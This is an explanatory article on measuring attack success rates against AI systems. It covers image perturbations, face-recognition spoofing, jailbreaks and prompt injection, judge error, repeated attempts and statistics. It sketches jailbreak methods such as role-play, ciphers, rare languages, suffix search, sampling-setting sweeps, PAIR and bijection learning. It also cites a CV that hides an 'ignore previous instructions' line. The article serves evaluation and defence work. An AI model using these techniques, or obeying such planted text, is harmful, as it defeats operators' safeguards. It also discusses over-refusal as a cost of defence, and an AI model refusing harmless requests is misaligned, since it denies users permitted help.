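# How the success of adversarial attacks on AI systems is reported, and which costs must be reported with it

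## Attacks, defences and the two kinds of error

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system do something its operator did not intend, such as mislabel an image, answer a request it should refuse, or open a gate to the wrong person. Researchers who test such attacks usually summarise the outcome as one percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that succeeded. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the field back to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found a general way to compute attacks on neural networks.

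A success rate needs explanation because attackers and defenders can both improve it without getting better at attack or defence. A defender can lower the rate by turning away honest users along with attackers. An attacker can raise it by altering the input more crudely, by making more attempts, or by counting as successes results that gained him nothing.

### Four attacks

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Many papers use the term more narrowly, for an input that the model handled correctly before the attacker made a small change to it. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph that an image classifier labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. After each pixel is shifted by at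 most 4 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to see, the classifier gives a wrong label. The attacker computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts all the pixels accordingly in a single step. The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation budget, often written epsilon. An attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

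In a jailbreak, the attacker is an ordinary user of a language model who wants an answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues list dozens of ways to get one. Users can ask the model to play a character without scruples, write the request in Morse code, or translate it into a language that is rare in the safety training. With more effort, they can run a search program that adjusts a string of characters until the model starts its reply with "Sure".

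In a prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker may never interact with the system directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line of text in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but a language model has no separate channel for instructions. It predicts the next piece of text from everything in its input. David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully fix this vulnerability.

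At a face-recognition gate, a camera compares a visitor's face with stored photographs. An attacker tries to match one of the photographs if they show people who may enter, or to match none if they show people who are barred. ID.me, which checks identities for American state agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, Vassilev and colleagues report. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of somebody else, mostly to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said a man used several wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

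### What a test measures

A tester can judge whether an attack succeeded only after setting a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what he knows, what he may change and what resources he may use. Gilmer and colleagues call this the rules of the game. The attacker's knowledge is usually described as white-box (he can read the model's internals), black-box (he can only submit inputs and see the outputs) or grey-box (anything in between).

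The rules on what the attacker may change, including whether he picks his own starting point, are easier to forget. A spammer builds his image from scratch, whereas someone who illegally streams a boxing match must start from that match and keep it watchable, though he can crop it or film it off a television. In the standard laboratory test, the attacker is given a random image and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attackers would be restricted in that way. Their best-known example concerns stickers designed to stop driverless cars from recognising a stop sign. Knocking the sign over also works, every time and in any light, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Under a threat model that allows this, the attack success rate is 100% and the stickers are pointless.

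Once the rules are fixed, the simplest form of the rate is a fraction:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attacks that succeeded}}{\text{attacks tried}}$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of tested requests that a judge marks as successful, where the judge is a person, a rule or another model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats ASR as an estimate of the true success probability, which nobody observes directly. This is the chance that a judge who made no mistakes would mark an attack as successful under the stated threat model.

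People who build defences tend to report the same thing from the other side, as robust accuracy. This is the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly after the attacker has done his worst within the budget. If the ASR counts only inputs that the model got right before the attack, the two are linked:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{ordinary accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

A classifier that is right on 90% of clean images and loses half of those to an attack has a robust accuracy of 45%.

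Both numbers are only as reliable as the attack used to measure them. Finding the worst possible change to an image is too hard to do exactly, so testers use an approximate search. If the search misses the worst change, the model looks more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues cite three follow-up studies that together found 18 published defences to be weaker than first reported. They also note that some papers report a defence holding up better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. This should not happen, since the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, and it suggests that the search got stuck.

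### One gate, two thresholds

A defence can fail by letting an attack through, or by treating a legitimate input as an attack. The second error is a false rejection; for language models, where it means declining a harmless request, the usual word is over-refusal. ASR counts only the first error. (Biometric standards measure both, under names of their own.)

For example, a face-recognition gate at an office scores how similar each visitor's live face is to the stored photograph, and opens if the score reaches a set value, the decision threshold. The operator tests the gate on 1,000 legitimate users and 100 attacks, first with a lax threshold and then with a strict one. The last row of the table shows the results for a locked gate.

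| Setting | Attacks that pass (of 100) | ASR | Users refused (of 1,000) | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax threshold | 20 | 20% | 10 | 1% |
| Strict threshold | 2 | 2% | 150 | 15% |
| Locked | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 100% |

The operator reduced this gate's ASR from 20% to 2% by turning a dial. The camera, the software and the stored photographs are the same as before. Reporting only that "ASR fell from 20% to 2%" would be true, but it would sound like a tenfold improvement in the technology.

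The same sentence would also be true of very different gates. With a better camera, the gate might stop 98 of the 100 attacks while still refusing only 10 of the 1,000 users, which would be real progress. If the operator instead replaced the software with a lottery that admitted two in every hundred visitors, about 2 of the 100 attacks would get in, so the ASR would again be about 2%, but about 980 of the 1,000 users would be refused. A gate that cannot distinguish employees from burglars can reach any ASR if the operator changes the share of visitors it admits. The same applies to chatbots, since one that refuses every request, harmful or harmless, is immune to jailbreaks.

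The strict setting stopped 18 more attacks and refused 140 more legitimate users, nearly eight for each additional attack stopped. But the test had one attacker for every ten users, a much higher proportion than an office would normally have. With ten attacks among a million legitimate visits and the same error rates as in the test, switching to the strict setting would stop one or two more attacks on average and refuse another 140,000 legitimate visits. The ASR alone is therefore not enough to choose a setting, because the strict one might still be right for the control room of a nuclear reactor but would be absurd for a canteen.

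Engineers can tell whether the gate itself got better from its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones at every threshold. One point on the office gate's curve is the lax setting, which stops 1% of users and 80% of attacks. Another is the strict setting, which stops 15% and 98%. Changing the threshold moves the gate to a different point on the same curve, while a better camera raises the curve. The lottery, like every other way of guessing, falls on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

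Vassilev and colleagues ask for much the same thing in AI security generally. They want researchers to measure the attributes of a new defence together and to compare defences on a Pareto plot, a chart with one axis per attribute. Their own plot shows accuracy against robustness to attack. A defence that gains on one axis but loses on the other does not count as an improvement. By that rule, the better camera is an improvement, but the strict threshold is no improvement on the lax one.

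### The cat and the dog

An attack, like a defence, can have a perfect success rate without being useful. Suppose a researcher reports an attack that changes an image classifier's answer 100% of the time by replacing each photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. The classifier correctly answers "cat" before the replacement and "dog" after it, so this is not an attack, because it has not caused any errors.

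The standard definitions do not rule this out. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three that researchers use. In these definitions, $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one, $f$ is the classifier's answer and $c$ is the true label.

- Prediction change: $f(x') \neq f(x)$, the answer differs from the earlier answer. The swap passes, because "dog" is not "cat".
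- Corrupted instance: $f(x') \neq c(x)$, the answer differs from the true label of the original. The swap passes again.
- Error region: $f(x') \neq c(x')$, the answer is wrong for the image now in front of the classifier. The swap fails, because the image does show a dog.

So two of the three would count the swap as a perfect attack. The usual robustness measure, as Gilmer and colleagues state it, is a corrupted-instance measure, which compares the model's answer with the label of the starting image. Making the attack targeted doesn't solve the problem, since "dog" may be the answer the attacker wanted.

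In practice, the perturbation budget rules out the swap. If the attacker may change the image only a little, a cat stays a cat, so the true label stays the same and the three definitions nearly coincide for an accurate classifier. The budget is therefore part of what "success" means, and an ASR for an image attack has no definite meaning without one. Even without a total swap, a generous budget will produce some altered images that a person would also hesitate over, and the classifier's changed answer is then hard to call an error.

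An attacker who rewrites a harmful request to get it past a language model's filter can remove whatever made it harmful. The model then answers, but the answer is of no use to a criminal. To exclude such cases, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of monitors for Google's language models, counts an attack as successful only if the monitor does not flag it and a rating model finds the response harmful, and at least as harmful as a baseline answer to the original request.

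### What can be traded for success

The gate and cat examples show two ways that making a rate look better can leave someone worse off. There are at least four such ways, and they affect different people.

A defender can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by accepting more false rejections, but these harm legitimate users. An employee may be locked out of her own office, or a nurse may be refused an answer to a question about overdoses. The operator is harmed later if these users stop using the system.

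Perceptibility is how readily a person notices that an input has been altered. Stronger changes to an image usually succeed more often but are easier to see, as Guo and colleagues note. Researchers mostly limit the change using a mathematical distance between images, which matches human perception only loosely. A visible change puts the attacker at risk of being spotted, and how much that matters depends on who is looking. For the pirate with the boxing match, it hardly matters, because his viewers are on his side and will put up with an ugly picture.

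The attacker also chooses how many attempts to make. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that succeeds once in a hundred tries has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90, even though the attack itself has not improved. Real attempts are seldom this independent, but making more of them still raises the chance of success. More attempts also take more time and computing, and increase the risk of detection. David C advises operators to watch for failed calls to a system's tools, since an attacker will probably need to refine the attack and the early failures may show up in the logs.

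The leniency of the judge is the exception, because it burdens neither the attacker nor the defender. It can mislead people who rely on the reported figure, such as a buyer choosing between two products whose makers used different judges. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its ASR was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the replies were. Buyers often cannot correct for such differences because, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, studies of jailbreaking seldom set out systematic criteria for success.

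## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate (ASR) is a fraction, and testers differ on what to count in the numerator and the denominator. One experiment can therefore produce several correctly calculated percentages.

### Which inputs to count

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attacker then alters all 1,000. The classifier now mislabels 400 of the 800 images it had labeled correctly, and it still mislabels the other 200.

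| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASR among images the classifier got right | 400 / 800 | 50% |
| ASR among all images | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Error rate under attack | (400 + 200) / 1,000 | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | (800 − 400) / 1,000 | 40% |

The two 40% figures are equal by coincidence. One is the share of answers that the attacker flipped and the other is the share that stayed correct, so if the attacker had flipped 500 answers, the figures would have been 50% and 30%. The error rate is the highest of the four figures because it includes 200 mistakes that the classifier made without the attack. If the attack had changed no answers, the error rate would still have been 20%.

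Many researchers use the first version. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that answer questions about videos, adding noise only to the soundtrack. Its ASR is the share of initially correct answers that were wrong after the attack. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) used the same fraction for simulated metal reflectors that confuse software for recognising tanks and other targets in radar images. It notes that researchers have called this quantity the fooling rate, the attack success rate and, originally, the error rate. "Error rate" is an unfortunate name, since in the example above the error rate is 60% and the ASR is 50%.

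The choice of denominator hardly matters for the radar software, because the models that Lemeire and colleagues attacked were right about 99% of the time before the attack, but it matters a lot for a weaker model. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all the images and equates the result with robust accuracy seen from the attacker's side. If a success means a flipped answer, readers also need the ordinary accuracy to work out the robust accuracy. An ASR of 40% among all images leaves the classifier above, which started at 80%, with a robust accuracy of 40%, but it would leave a classifier that started at 95% with 55%.

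A jailbreak's success rate can include "harmful" requests that the language model would have answered anyway, just as an attack on an image classifier can get credit for images that were already misclassified. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues examine 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote for a large study of jailbreaks. Without any jailbreak, the models in that study complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests, and with over 80% in some categories. Many of the requests are innocuous, such as one asking how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where a compliant answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules. They considered seven borderline and two plainly allowed.

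### What the attacker has to achieve

The numerator depends on the attacker's aim. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) gives two rates for the same attack, one untargeted (any wrong answer counts) and one targeted (only the attacker's chosen answer counts). The targeted rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate. If only 40 of the 400 flipped images in the example received the label the attacker wanted, the targeted ASR would be 5%, compared with an untargeted ASR of 50%.

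Some testers also require that the attack go undetected. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* multiplies the ASR by the share of altered images that an automatic detector misses. If the detector misses one altered image in ten, an ASR of 40% falls to 4%.

With an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a database or a web browser, the attacker usually wants something done. The result may be a matter of degree, so testers have to choose a cut-off. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that analyse databases, sets a separate one for each of three goals:

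- An attempt to hijack the agent succeeds if it causes any unauthorised effect.
- An attempt to mislead the user succeeds if the agent reports a figure within 10% of the target value.
- An attempt to waste resources succeeds if the agent uses more than five times the computing or time of a harmless request.

These choices are sensible, but under them an attack that quadruples the victim's bill counts as a failure. The study also varies the last two cut-offs to see how much they matter, and reports the full spread of outcomes for the hijacking attacks.

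Averaging over goals can also hide large differences in how often attacks succeed, and it gives harmless and damaging attacks the same weight. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran experiments on hijacking agents and recommends looking at success task by task as well as in total. In those experiments, according to the software company Weights & Biases, some attacks, such as getting the agent to run a malicious script, succeeded far more often and did much more damage than others, such as getting it to send a harmless email.

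### One attempt or many

Despite its name, the attack success rate in tests of language models is usually a share of goals rather than of attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. A goal is something the attacker wants, such as instructions for building a phishing website, and he may attempt it any number of times. One-shot success counts a single attempt per goal. Best-of-K success counts a goal as met if at least one of K attempts works.

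An attack's success rate per attempt can be far lower than its best-of-$K$ success rate. Under the formula given earlier for independent attempts, $1-(1-p)^K$, an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a best-of-392 success rate of $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model from Meta, compared with 31% for an established rival method. Their method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. They generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. The rival method spends 500 steps searching for a string of characters to add to the request, but Huang and colleagues used only the final string and generated one reply.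 Chouldechova and colleagues criticized this comparison of a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate. They suggest that a fairer test would have given the rival 392 tries as well, using strings from earlier in its search.

They also tested whether the random settings had any effect by themselves. They collected 49 replies to each of the same 100 requests under each setting, from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. One-shot success stayed at around 20% under nearly all the settings and changed only at the most random ones, but best-of-49 success rose steadily with randomness.

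This is possible because very different patterns can produce the same average. Suppose a model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80. Its one-shot and best-of-49 rates are both 20%, since asking again never helps. If the model instead complies with every request one time in five, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is practically 100%. Greater randomness moved Llama 2 part of the way from the first pattern towards the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more of them went from no real chance to a small one, which is enough for an attacker who keeps trying.

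In a last experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, the judge accepted at least one reply. Chu and colleagues had tried 17 jailbreaks on the model, counting a request as a success if any of about 50 attempts worked. The best reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence of a real difference, and the harmless requests on the list will have raised both figures. Still, much of what these jailbreaks achieved seems to have been available to anyone who sent the unmodified requests 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues propose plain repetition as the baseline that any new best-of-K jailbreak should have to beat.

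### Comparing the same quantity

Two ASRs are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are comparable, a condition that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. They give the analogy of judging a new drug better than an old one because more patients were alive two years after taking the new drug than three years after taking the old one. A tester can define the quantity by stating which responses count as success, what population of goals the test requests represent, and what access, resources and attempts the attacker has. Even then, the measurement may be poor, for instance if the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on the other.

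It is easy to overlook that an attack success rate depends on which goals were tested. Researchers often report that a model is more vulnerable on one subject than another, say on adult content than on crime. Unless they matched the requests for difficulty, this may only mean that the requests about adult content were milder. Even without matching, the comparison makes sense if both sets come from what users actually ask, because the rates then describe how often the model fails in practice.

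Tests on images have the same problem. *Back in Black* (2021) looks at two attacks on the same image classifier, which their inventors had reported as succeeding 92.2% and 100% of the time. These percentages alone don't show which attack is stronger, because papers differ in the limits an altered image must stay within to count as a success.

Attack success rates are also confusing because results can be combined in different ways. Suppose an attacker has ten goals and three templates for rewording requests. Template A works for goals 1 to 4, template B for goals 3 to 6, and template C only for goal 7.

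| What the tester reports | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the templates | (4 + 4 + 1) / 30 | 30% |
| Best single template, used for every goal | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Any template that works, goal by goal | 7 / 10 | 70% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both the 40% kind of figure and the 70% kind. They also found that the code published alongside papers often omits the calculation, so a reader may be unable to find out which kind a paper reports.

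### One attack, many settings

Most jailbreaks come with settings of this sort, and a paper often quotes the result for the one that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting the success rate for every setting tested, together with two summary numbers. Their Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) describes how far the best setting stands above the average:

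$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

The VSM is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. For the three templates above, the VSM is (40 − 30) / 40 = 0.25 and the union coverage is 70%.

Maple and colleagues tried this on two known jailbreaks, PAIR and bijection learning, using 100 harmful requests and three small open models. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewords the request based on the target's replies. They used nine settings for it, combining three persuasion styles with one, two or three rounds of rewording. Bijection learning teaches the target a cipher through examples and then makes the request in that cipher. They used 36 settings for it.

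| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection on Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection on Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection on Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The best ASR here overstates how well the attack works in an average setting and understates the risk to a defender. The cipher attack on Mistral-7B reached 81%, about five times what an average setting achieved, but every one of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting. Llama-3.1-8B looks fairly safe at 17% but much less safe at 43%.

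Maple and colleagues consider the strongest objection to be that a real attacker will use the best setting, so the best ASR is the right thing to report. They answer that an attacker can try every setting in turn and do better than with the best one alone. This seems right, and it makes union coverage a best-of-K rate, with K equal to 9 or 36. Like all such rates, it can rise but never fall as the tester adds settings. Maple and colleagues also ran each cipher setting only once per request, so repeating the best setting 36 times, the baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for, might have produced some of the gain from 81% to 100%.

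A different problem with the VSM is that it depends on which settings the tester includes, and adding ineffective ones raises it. On Mistral-7B, 20 of the 36 cipher settings succeeded on no more than 2% of the requests. If Maple and colleagues had left those out, the mean would have been higher and the VSM lower, with no change in the attack. They ask authors to list the settings they tested, and that list is probably more useful than the VSM. They answer a complaint about expense by noting that anyone who reports a best setting must already have run the others.

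### Success by number of attempts

Some developers now publish success rates for several numbers of attempts in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe how its developer tested it. The figures below cover four Anthropic models and are for prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat, a technology news site. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The last column applies the formula $1-(1-p)^K$ to the one-attempt rate, as if every goal were equally hard.

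| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured rates rise steeply with the number of attempts, but always less steeply than the formula predicts. The most likely reason is that some goals are harder than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy ones but rarely on the rest. Successive attempts may also be too similar to count as independent. In either case, the one-attempt rate isn't enough to calculate the 100-attempt rate. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts near-certain success, but the attacks failed on more than a third of the goals.

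An attack's success rate depends at least as much on where the agent works as on the number of attempts. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. In graphical interfaces the rate was 78.6%, which additional safeguards reduced to 57.1%.

Other developers publish less than Anthropic. In June 2026 VentureBeat compared documents from four companies. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, from a test with known attacks. Google had published no prompt injection test for Gemini 3. VentureBeat found one benchmark for Meta's Llama models, which had 97 tasks and no breakdown by number of attempts.

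Government testers found the same effect. When the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, repeated its hijacking attacks several times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases. CAISI now recommends multiple attempts as the more realistic test, because a language model may respond differently each time and a real attacker can try again.

The attack success rates of 63% and 2% for Anthropic models a few generations apart are not directly comparable, because the first is for 100 attempts and the second for 15, and the attacks differed. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that the benchmark used for Opus 5 replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score. Comparisons within the new benchmark are more reliable, and on it attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and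 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Attackers who adapt

A threat model allows the attacker many methods, and worst-case success is what the best of them would achieve. A tester tries only some of them. Apart from luck and mistakes by the judge, the measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on worst-case success. A more skilled or patient attacker might do better under the same rules, and could still use the attacks already found.

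The measured success rate can vary widely with the attack used. Lemeire and colleagues used four standard search methods, each with the same number of evaluations, to find the best positions for four radar reflectors. The weakest method found an arrangement that fooled the target software 35% of the time. The strongest reached 63.6%, and 69.1% after some tuning. Reflectors in random positions fooled the software 7.4% of the time. The software and the rules were the same throughout, so a tester who had tried only the weakest method would have reported the system as roughly twice as robust as it was. Hussain and colleagues found an even wider range when they attacked one video model under identical conditions, changing only which part of the model's processing the noise was meant to disrupt. On one set of questions, the attack success rate ranged from 10% to 96%.

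An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence. A fixed list of attacks stays the same, and a developer who knows the list can train a model to resist it without making the model much safer against other attacks. CAISI therefore insists on adaptive testing, since red teaming (deliberate attack by testers) can find new weaknesses in a system that resists all the old attacks. One of Anthropic's system cards has separate sections for outside red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find.

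Having many people attack a system is another way to get adaptive attacks. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which over 400 entrants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. The success rate counted by model was therefore 100%, although most individual attempts failed.

An attack success rate (ASR) gives a lower bound on the worst case, but attacks may succeed less often in ordinary use. Most real attackers have less skill and time than a research team, and many will give up after a few failures. Product certifiers deal with this by rating how much knowledge, time and equipment an attack needs. Without such a rating, a low ASR may mean either a strong defence or a weak attack.

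### How many trials are enough

Even with a fixed attack and a perfect judge, a test on a limited number of goals gives only an estimate. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured ASR and $n$ is the number of independent trials, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For the classifier that lost 400 of its 800 correct answers, the interval is 50% plus or minus 3.5 points. The best PAIR setting on Mistral-7B succeeded on 69 of 100 requests, which gives an interval from about 60% to 78%.

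The trials must be independent, which repeated attempts at the same goal seldom are. The model in the earlier example always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the others. A tester who makes 50 attempts at each request has 5,000 results, and the formula with $n = 5{,}000$ gives 20% plus or minus about 1 point. But the repeated attempts add no information about how the model would treat a new request, so the correct $n$ for estimating that is 100, and the margin is about 8 points.

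Picking the best of many settings introduces another error. If 36 settings all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested on a different set of 100 requests, the best will typically score around 60% by luck alone. A tester can avoid this by choosing the setting on one group of requests and measuring its success on another.

Small differences between models deserve the same caution. The system card, as quoted by Schneier on Security, calls Opus 5 the most robust model tested, with a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% against 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to TechFeed, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. If each attack is an independent trial, the interval around 2.0% runs from roughly 1% to 3%, which includes the figure for Mythos 5. The results of attacks in the same scenario are probably correlated, so the real interval is likely to be wider. Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6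 Sol, which had a rate of 20.0%, is far too big to be due to chance.

The formula breaks down when no attack succeeds, because it then gives 0% plus or minus nothing. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If each trial succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound:

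$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. This is a good result, but if the true rate were 2.3%, an attacker who planted instructions in 100 new scenarios of the same kind would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios with no successful attacks, and the bound would still cover only attacks like the ones in the test.

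## Who decides that an attack succeeded, and how often they are wrong

An attack on an image classifier is easy to score. Each test image comes with a label, such as "cat", and if the attacker has changed the image only slightly, a program can check whether the classifier's answer still matches the label. An attack on a language model is harder to score because the model replies in free text. Countless different replies could help someone build a phishing website, and a reply can also look helpful while leaving out everything essential. No list of right answers covers every case, so a judge has to read each reply and decide whether the attack succeeded.

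Early jailbreak studies used a word search as the judge, counting any reply as a success unless it began with a stock refusal phrase (Mu, 2026, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*). This costs almost nothing, but a reply can avoid those phrases and still contain nothing useful. Other researchers used classifiers built to detect toxic language, which can miss dangerous instructions written in a neutral tone. Researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge, because having experts read thousands of replies is slow and expensive. Some give an ordinary chat model a marking guide, and others train a classifier for this one task.

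### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes. Let $a$ be the true success probability. Out of many attacks, a fraction $a$ really succeed, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of those. The remaining $1-a$ fail, and the judge wrongly accepts a fraction FPR of them. Adding the two gives the ASR that a tester should expect to report:

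$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a)$$

False positives dominate when attacks rarely work. If 2% of attacks succeed, a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will report a success rate of about 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the successes it counts will be mistakes. Even if no attack worked, it would report a success rate of 5%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova et al.) uses the formula to show how one judge can give different scores to two equally vulnerable systems.

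| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B. The judge is more likely to label a reply a success when it comes from system B, but it is right 80% of the time on both systems, so a tester who checked only its accuracy would not notice the problem.

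A judge can be wrong more often about one model than another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave a jailbreak an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so the two judges disagreed about which model the jailbreak succeeded on more often. Attacks can also differ in how often they fool the judge. Some jailbreaks add a string of gibberish to the request, and the model may then produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for a harmful answer.

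### Correcting the rate

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $a$:

$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 replies. The humans found about 270 of the replies (45%) harmful. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, trained for this task, and the others were small chat models given a short marking guide. Gao's results imply the rates below. The last column, 1 / (TPR − FPR), is how many points the corrected rate moves when the reported ASR moves by one point.

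| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR it would report | Effect of one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 1.2 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 1.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 8% | 6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 3% | 19 points |

The correction turns all four reported rates back into 45% because the error rates come from the same replies. In a new test, it would be much less reliable for the weaker judges. Qwen2.5-3B caught only 16 of the 270 harmful replies, so its TPR could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. If it reported an ASR of 3% on new replies, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. If a judge's TPR and FPR are equal, it is no better than random guessing, and the correction can't be calculated because it would divide by zero.

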